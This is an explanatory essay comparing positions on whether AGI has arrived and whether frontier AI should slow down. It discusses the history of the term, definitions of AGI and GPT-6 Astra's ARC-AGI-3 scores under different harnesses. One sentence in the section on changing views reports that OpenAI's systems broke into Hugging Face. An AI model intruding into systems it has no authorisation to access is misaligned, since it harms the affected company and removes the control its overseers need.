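# Has AGI Arrived, and Should AI Slow Down? The Main Positions and Their Arguments

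## Two separate questions: whether AGI exists and how fast AI should advance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad cognitive ability at about human level. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, soon said outright that AGI had arrived. Within ten days of the launch, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for a global slowdown of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

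Brockman and Huang were talking about whether an existing system counts as AGI, while Amodei and Altman were talking about how fast companies should advance the most capable systems. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, though people often argue as if it did. Explaining why requires defining some terms.

### The basic terms

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. Developers train such a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. They then train it further by rewarding useful answers and finished tasks. These numbers ordinarily stay fixed once customers are using the model, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless other software saves it and feeds it back in. This division between training and use matters to both questions. Some critics deny that current models are general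 because the models don't keep learning while in use, and a proposal to slow down can restrict the training of new models while leaving the old ones in service.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as GPT-6 Astra was in September 2026. The quarrel over speed is mostly about frontier models. (Hardly anyone wants to hold up the next spam filter.)

To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends partly on the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Every test needs one. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark that puts the player in unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness of ARC Prize,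 the organisation behind the test, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. Anyone who claims that a system has passed a benchmark should therefore say what the system includes.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. It is easily confused with AGI, and Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* offers a good way to distinguish them, which is to treat breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether a machine is conscious. The confusion matters because "AGI is here" is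 alarming if it means that machines outthink everyone at everything, but fairly mild if it means that a chatbot can take on most subjects.

The last term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation shortens the work on the next, progress could speed up without any more human researchers. How much it would speed up depends on the parts of the work that software cannot shorten, such as waiting for chips. The process requires skill at AI research, so a system could contribute to it while still failing at many everyday tasks that an ordinary adult can do. A person can therefore worry about recursive self-improvement without believing that AGI exists.

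### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in a 1997 paper about war that Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper, Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, concerns assemblers, which are hypothetical machines that would build things, including weapons, molecule by molecule, and would also build copies of themselves. But Gubrud thought advanced AI could produce much the same dangers even if assemblers never worked.

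Gubrud argued that people limit how much a country can manufacture and how hard it can fight, because they get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest, and resist being herded into a senseless war. By 1997 computers had already taken over many kinds of brain work, but no machine was a general replacement for the human brain. With such a machine, factories and armies could run themselves, and a fully automated production system could in principle reproduce itself, though Gubrud conceded that it would do so more slowly than assemblers. In the assembler case, forces double with each generation, so a country that falls one generation behind faces roughly twice its own forces. Each side then has a reason to start building first and, as the arsenals grow, to strike first.

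Gubrud used "general" to mean AI that could fill any post a human fills. His definition of advanced artificial general intelligence requires a system to be at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, and to be able to acquire general knowledge, work with it and reason from it. The system must also be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He deliberately left out consciousness. He also expected real systems to be only roughly human-like and to bypass human equivalence by odd routes, a prediction that fits today's very uneven models fairly well.

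Gubrud gave no test for whether a model meets this definition, and a 1997 paper can't be taken as its author's judgment of GPT-6 Astra. Current models most easily meet the clause about general knowledge. The clause about usability is far harder to meet, because Gubrud's examples include organising a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle, and a model that excels only at the desk-based tasks among these would meet only part of it.

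Gubrud called for continued nuclear disarmament and a global treaty against placing or testing weapons in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He wanted nations to let their treaty partners monitor their territory, so that nobody could start a large build-up in secret. In the long run he saw no alternative to an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime", under which countries would keep their local laws. These proposals would restrict arsenals and the use of force, but he did not propose that anyone stop AI research.

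Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of "artificial general intelligence", and a second group later arrived at the term independently. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese-language essay on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, recounts how this happened. By about 2000, people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters. In 2001, some researchers who regretted the loss of the field's original ambition, to build machines with the whole of human intelligence, planned a book together. They rejected "Real AI" as a title, and nobody was happy with "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, then suggested on the mailing list that a book about machines with general ability might as well be called "artificial general intelligence". The abbreviation was easy to say, and the group settled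 on the term in 2002. Around 2005, Gubrud, whom they didn't know, told them in an online discussion that he had used the term years before, and they checked and found that he had.

These researchers used the new name to say that the field should be ambitious again. Ben Goertzel, another of the pioneers, told Musser that in the 1990s people took anyone who talked of building real thinking machines for "a nutcase". The group did not mean the name to mark an endpoint. They fully expected machines to go past the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", and Gubrud did not think machines would stop there either. Their view is a little awkward for today's argument over whether machines have crossed that line.

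OpenAI later gave the term a commercial use. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. For years, its agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, said that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology once OpenAI's board declared AGI. Huxiu reports that in April 2026 the two companies replaced this condition with fixed dates. When Brockman later welcomed everyone to the AGI era, declaring AGI no longer affected those rights.

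### Why a single line misplaces people

Press guides to the debate often arrange people along a single line. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* puts the "doomers", who warn of catastrophe, at one end and the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, at the other, with large companies in a cautious middle. The New York Times also sorted people by how fast they want AI to advance, with a column for those who had changed their position.

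Such a line can show who wants AI to advance faster, but it can't show what people believe about AI. An earlier forum post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, divides the debate into doomers, boosters and "realists", who doubt that anything like AGI is close. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks that boosters play down. Realists and boosters agree that extinction is not a pressing worry. Boosters and doomers agree that progress is extremely quick and that AGI may be only a few years off. The three camps can't be ordered on a line because each disagrees with the other two on some issue, while dividing a line in two always leaves the middle camp on the same side as one of the others.

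Sorting people into more than two camps helps, but less than one might hope, because the basis for sorting can change from group to group. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions that Katie McQue wrote for NPR, includes effective accelerationists and the tech right, the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethicists and those who regard AI as a normal technology. A wish for speed defines the accelerationists. Safetyists and effective altruists share a fear of catastrophe, and McQue separates them mainly by role: the altruists generally provide the money, while the safetyists do the research and campaigning. Yet she lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute and has warned of extinction for two decades, among the altruists. AI ethicists are defined by the harms they put first, such as biased systems and mass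 surveillance. The populist right is part of a political coalition, but McQue also places Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, under that heading because he joined the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon in calling for restrictions. Sanders wants an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wants a slower pace and wants to cut China off from American AI.

None of these headings depends on whether a person thinks AGI exists, and that is the disagreement they obscure most. The New York Times puts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, "in the middle" because he wants what he calls smart regulation. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a leading voice of the normal-technology group, would probably rank near him on any scale of alarm. Both sound moderate, but they expect very different things from the next five years. Hassabis compares the stakes of AI to those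 of climate change, while Narayanan, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, expects bottlenecks in the economy to spread the effects over decades, regardless of the progress on capability charts.

### The two questions apart

It is clearer to ask separately whether any existing system counts as AGI and whether frontier AI should advance faster than now, at the same pace, more slowly, or not at all. Three people close to the centre of the debate show how freely the answers can be combined.

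Huang says that AGI has arrived and is one of the industry's leading opponents of a slowdown. Altman wants a slower pace, but about a week before Astra's release he still said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI. He expected it to have an internal system that qualified by the end of 2026. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for research behind modern AI, has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he also dismisses warnings of existential danger as overblown. The Standard mentions him right after Huang in its account of those who want AI to advance faster, though the two disagree sharply about whether AGI exists.

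None of the three contradicts himself. Someone who believes that AGI is here may conclude that the danger has arrived and developers should stop, or may notice that the world looks much as it did last year and conclude that the fear was overdone. Someone who believes that AGI is still to come may see no reason to slow down, or may think this is the last good time to prepare. The two questions are logically independent, but the answers may well be related in practice, for instance because people who already dread the technology are quicker, or slower, to accept that it has reached a milestone.

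Some evidence counts against the simplest version of that suspicion, which is that alarm about AI makes people too ready to see AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described an exchange from around the end of 2025. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Many of the people who worry about extinction from AI, Cotra included, answered that it was not. This one exchange proves little about the general pattern.

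People can also change their minds about speed for reasons unrelated to AGI. After OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, Altman said that it might be time to slow down. Such a break-in is a reason for caution whether or not the systems involved count as AGI.

### What a position consists of

A full position in this debate includes a definition of AGI, evidence, an inference from that evidence, and a policy. Gubrud's paper has all four. He defined AGI by its ability to replace people in industry and war. His evidence was the crises of the Cold War and the growth of computing power, which he expected to match the human brain at equal cost within a few decades. He inferred that automated production would make an armed peace unstable. His policy was arms control with inspections.

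The definition, the evidence and the inference can each fail separately. The definition may be missing. AGI Society point out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test when they spoke in September. Nobody can check such a claim without one. The evidence may be sound but not fit the definition. For example, a high score in unfamiliar puzzle environments is impressive, but it is weak evidence that a system can do most economically valuable work. The inference may depend on an assumption that its author never defends. In Gubrud's argument, a machine that can fill any human post leads to war only if governments keep distrusting each other and build as fast as they can.

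People can agree that rival states will race for a technology and still disagree about policy. Gubrud expected states to race for decisive technology and concluded that they must bind one another by treaty before the race began. The tech right, as described in McQue's guide, also sees a race, between the United States and China, but concludes that America should drop rules that might slow the country down.

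## How the choice of definition decides whether a system counts as AGI

Researchers were proposing ways to recognise a thinking machine long before anyone spoke of AGI. The proposals measure different things and set different thresholds, so one model can satisfy some and fall short of others. On September 10, 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society compared the model's published results with many of these proposals. It noted that the field still has no generally accepted test for AGI, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities the proposals require.

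A test can also misjudge whether a system meets the test's own standard. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives an example of a false positive in Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues. In a false negative, a capable test-taker does badly because the procedure is unfamiliar. Both worries come up in the dispute over Astra's best-known result.

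### Conversation and reward

In the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing set no pass mark for intelligence, though he predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that in practice the game often shows how easy people are to fool. Language models already pass some versions of it, and Morris and colleagues conclude that passing isn't enough to count as AGI. For Astra itself, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

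In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years before, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a formula for what they called universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. Each μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions and gives out rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. The sum covers every environment in E, and the factor containing K gives simpler ones more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000.

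The formula gives a high score to an agent that does well almost anywhere, which is close to what people mean by "general". But it doesn't specify what score a system needs to count as AGI. Setting that threshold would require working out a typical person's score, and no program can calculate K for every environment. K also depends on the choice of programming language, so the weights are partly arbitrary. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later designed a similar but more practical test, in which a computer generates the environments during the test.

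### Paid work

OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues approve of the definition's focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it. But some abilities that most people would call intelligent, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined economic value. Even a capable system produces economic value only if someone deploys it, which legal or social obstacles may prevent. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and whether physical work counts.

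Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once tried to set an exact threshold for AGI by tying it to profits of around $100 billion. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reply that technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent.

OpenAI's published results for Astra cover only samples of paid work. AGI Society lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra scored much higher, 97.6%, on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. None of these percentages alone shows whether Astra works better than the people who do such tasks for a living.

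Astra is also not clearly ahead of its rivals at coding. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on which Astra scored 67, level with two of Anthropic's models and behind a third, Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 70. If Astra's coding is evidence of AGI, so is the coding of those models. TNW adds that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Small differences between scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a system is AGI.

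### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a ladder of levels to replace the single threshold. They separate performance, how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, the range of tasks it does that well. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison includes only people who have the skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of adults fluent in English.

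Morris and colleagues count a system as AGI at a given level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. AlphaFold does not count as AGI because its superhuman performance is limited to a narrow task, predicting the shapes of proteins. The same researchers rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI, although it had already reached the higher Competent level on a few tasks, such as writing short essays.

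"Levels of AGI" places other people's definitions on its scale, which explains much of the disagreement. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models were already AGI, they were describing Emerging AGI. OpenAI's definition best matches Exceptional AGI, three levels higher. So two people can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

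Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks", and said nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard benchmark. Three years later, there was still no such benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, finds that existing tests do not cover the breadth of human cognition or compare systems robustly with people. It divides cognition into ten faculties, and Huxiu reports that the company offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where tests were most lacking.

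The ladder is also coarser on generality than on performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticise it for classing every system as either "narrow" or "general", and propose five degrees of generality instead. Those degrees would help classify a model such as Astra, which is plainly not narrow but may still have gaps.

### Efficiency at learning

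François Chollet, the researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, doubts that one can measure intelligence by counting skills. With enough training data, developers can buy skill at a task without giving the system any general ability to reason, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument of 2019. He therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

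$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has met before. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. The full formula also weights each task by its importance and fixes the level of skill the system must reach. Suppose two players with the same background reach the same skill at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 moves and the other after 2,000. The first is more intelligent by this definition.

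ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, bases its threshold on this idea. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But nobody knows how to add up the priors of a model trained on much of the internet. ARC Prize tries to get around this by using puzzles that require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist or that some things pursue goals, and counting the actions a player needs. This is sensible, but it leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. If pretraining helped Astra with these puzzles, the full formula would lower its score to account for that help, but the test does not. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and still learn better.

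### Ten domains and ten tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities. To measure this, they draw on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They divide cognition into ten domains, each worth 10%, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models, in points out of ten.

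| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but both models scored zero on storing new memories. A typical item in that domain requires the model to recall the main conflict of a film that the user showed it the previous weekend.

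The totals depend on adding up the domain scores. If the weakest domain set the score instead, both models would get zero and the measured progress would disappear. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to consider such a rule when they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more general criticism that the psychological theory is fixed but the weights, the adaptation of human tests to machines and the method of aggregation are discretionary. The human standard is also rather high. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents mastery across every domain, which a college degree doesn't guarantee.

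The last of the main tests is a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote that paper, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Some of the tasks are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Others require writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code or translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

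Three of the ten tasks require a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system that managed the other seven would still need one of these to reach eight. Hardly any human could pass, so the test demands much more than the abilities of one ordinary adult. Even passing might not establish that a system is AGI. Morris and colleagues said of an earlier list of five tasks by Marcus that failing some of them may show that a system is not AGI, but that succeeding at all of them may not show that it is.

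### Astra against each definition

The table below extends AGI Society's comparison to all of these definitions. "Untested" means that the published results discussed here don't settle the matter.

| Definition | Threshold | Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | A judge can't tell it from a person | Untested | The evidence comes from earlier GPT models |
| Universal intelligence | None | Untested | Nobody can calculate the exact score |
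| Economically valuable work | Outperforms people at most of it | Untested | Benchmarks cover samples of computer work |
| Levels of AGI, Emerging | An unskilled person, on most cognitive tasks | Met | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | The median skilled adult, on most cognitive tasks | Untested | There is no standard benchmark |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Human efficiency in new games | Not met | 62.7% |
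| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | Human efficiency in new games | Met | 99.9% |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency in full | Any human skill, learned as efficiently | Untested | ARC-AGI-3 covers only one kind of task |
| Ten-domain score | 100% | Untested | The published scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Eight out of ten | Untested | Results bear on only a few of the tasks |

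Most of the verdicts are "untested", so people who confidently declare or deny AGI on these definitions are usually extrapolating. A few of the untested verdicts are easier to guess. For example, a perfect ten-domain score would require lasting memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. The only two verdicts that contradict each other are about the same model on the same benchmark.

### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

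An ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, which build on one another.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores an AI on each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops one lucky shortcut from inflating the result. The squaring is meant to penalise brute force, because a program that tries everything may eventually win but will have learned very inefficiently.

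For the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game for the first time at a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it describes a typical successful player. "Humans can solve 100%" means that for each game, at least some people can solve it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. Astra earned even its lower score on a harder set, so it probably already does better than the average tester, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in that comparison.

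The two harnesses differ in what information they retain. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes in its visible replies, but OpenAI found in July that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, summarising a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, while the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $19,000. In its maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

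Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with extended reasoning off. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting but 35.2% with reasoning off. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes it makes them look confused. The low score would then be a false negative. The complaint seems largely fair, since human testers could remember their plans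 from one move to the next.

ARC Prize replies that a minimal, shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It had earlier made a stronger objection to special harnesses, after researchers at Duke University built one knowing a few of the public games. That harness raised another model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores from such a harness mostly reflect the ingenuity of its designers. That objection doesn't apply to the adapter, whose features are general and available to any developer. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

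A widely shared comparison misleadingly put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol was tested with the standard harness. TNW points out that the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

### Why saturating the benchmark does not prove AGI

OpenAI claims in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it has practically no room left to improve on the test. ARC Prize accepts that Astra surpassed human efficiency by the test's own measure and calls this meaningful progress. But ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that saturation would not be proof of AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

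Passing ARC Prize's benchmark would not establish that a system is AGI, mainly because the test is narrow. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI", namely fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency. ARC Prize's own definition of AGI covers any skill that a human can acquire, so failing the games would count against a claim of AGI, although passing them would leave most human skills untested.

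A second reason is that models can learn the style of a test. ARC Prize believes this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, perhaps by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly translated the numbers in a puzzle into the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. ARC Prize doesn't accuse Astra of this, and it designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to be unlike the public ones. But if a model trains on millions of similar puzzles, the test could again measure the skill it already has rather than its ability to learn.

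ARC Prize has kept the same definition of AGI while replacing two benchmarks and planning another. Only the sample of skills has changed, though critics may feel that the foundation is moving the goalposts, and it openly calls the gap between AI and people a moving target. The more serious weakness is that no number of samples can show that a system meets the standard of "any skill", so the definition is much better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it.

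### Judging the model or the whole system

TNW concludes that "an assembled system" scored the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. This is only partly right, because OpenAI uses the same two memory features in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Most customers therefore use something closer to the system that scored 99.9%. Bauschard adds that people rely on notebooks, calculators and one another, so it isn't obvious why a machine should be tested without its tools.

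Hendrycks and colleagues give such aids less credit. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a huge working memory to make up for a missing long-term one, because this is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Compaction seems to be an example, since it helps Astra get through a long game but doesn't make it a better player next month. Huxiu similarly notes that Astra discards the compact notation it invented to keep track of the games after they end.

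If a definition of AGI allows tools, whether a system qualifies can also depend on which tools are allowed. ARC Prize tested Astra with PRO-LONG, an outside harness that let the model run its own code. Astra wrote navigation programs, search algorithms and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took an older model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. If any harness is acceptable, earlier models could already have achieved much of what Astra did.

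Either the model or the whole system can be a reasonable unit to judge. Someone who wants to know what AI will do to the labour market should judge the systems that companies actually deploy, while someone comparing models should run them all in the same harness. But an assessment has to use the same unit throughout. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by Forrester, an analyst firm that sells a report on the subject, says that Astra meets the definition Forrester published 13 months earlier. It adds that the model should be "in the right harness", so its claim is about a system. That system should then face every task without engineers rebuilding the harness each time.

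The same rule excludes the achievements of other systems. Shortly after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof therefore can't count as Astra's discovery, though it may show what OpenAI can build.

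### How reliable a system must be

A definition can settle the tasks, the threshold and the system, and still leave open how often the system must succeed. Time horizons make the effect of this choice visible. METR, a research organisation, measures how long skilled people need for a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

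Here p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a skilled person time t, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

Huxiu cites a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. It attributes these figures to GPT-6, but they look like METR's numbers for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so they should not count as a measurement of Astra. They still show that, for a single model, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

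If a definition required AGI to complete a full day's skilled work, or eight hours, then on these figures the model would pass if the required success rate were 50% and fail if it were 80%. Its estimated chance of completing an eight-hour task is about 56%, which is useful only if somebody can easily check the result. If the curve keeps its shape, the model would reach a 95% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less. This is an extrapolation and could be far off, since the curve is least reliable at its ends.

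The natural standard for reliability is the success rate of the people the model is supposed to match, rather than perfection, because skilled people also fail at long tasks. Marcus once defined general intelligence similarly, as having resourcefulness and reliability comparable to ours. Reliability was also the main reason Morris and colleagues rejected the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They argued that a model that can attempt mathematics or code but often gets it wrong has breadth without enough performance.

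## The case that AGI already exists

People were announcing AGI well before GPT-6 Astra. In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of it in GPT-4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts that the model could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, went further, arguing in the magazine *Noema* that chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and follow instructions for tasks they weren't trained to do. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was crude by later standards but still general-purpose. On this view, chatbots can have faults and still be AGI because they are general.

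The economist Tyler Cowen relied on his impressions instead. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, he wrote that he thought it was AGI. He invited doubters to question it at length and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. This is a fair challenge to people who keep raising their standards, but the answer depends on what they ask of the model, which will impress someone with questions about economic history more than someone who wants it to run a shop for a month.

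The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quoted in January, thought the key word in AGI was "general". Engineers had trained earlier landmark systems, such as AlphaGo, for one purpose each, while language models turned out to be useful far beyond what they were trained to do. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan also gave a tactical reason for declaring AGI, which was that it would stop the industry from promising utopia in return for a little more money. That may be a good reason to declare AGI, but it isn't evidence that AGI exists.

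The February 2026 forum post *AGI is Here* gave four criteria for AGI: the system can think, plan, achieve goals and "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were "minimum viable AGI". The last criterion is very lenient, since a model can make a meaningful attempt at a task and still fail. One commenter complained that the post gave no examples of the models meeting the other three.

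### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful version of the claim appeared in *Nature* the same month. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. The four authors, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, work at the University of California San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

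1. Humans are the standard. Individual people have general intelligence, so it can't require anything that most people lack.
2. General intelligence comes in degrees. It takes enough breadth, meaning ability across many domains, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within them. There is no exact threshold, and a system needn't be perfect, master every field, work like a brain or surpass people.
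3. Current language models have this breadth and depth.
4. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. It is only fair to judge machines the same way, and the best explanation of what the models do is that they are generally intelligent.
5. Current language models are therefore AGI.

For the third step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in the university's summary. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They claim that frontier models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement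 for AGI because so few people reach it.

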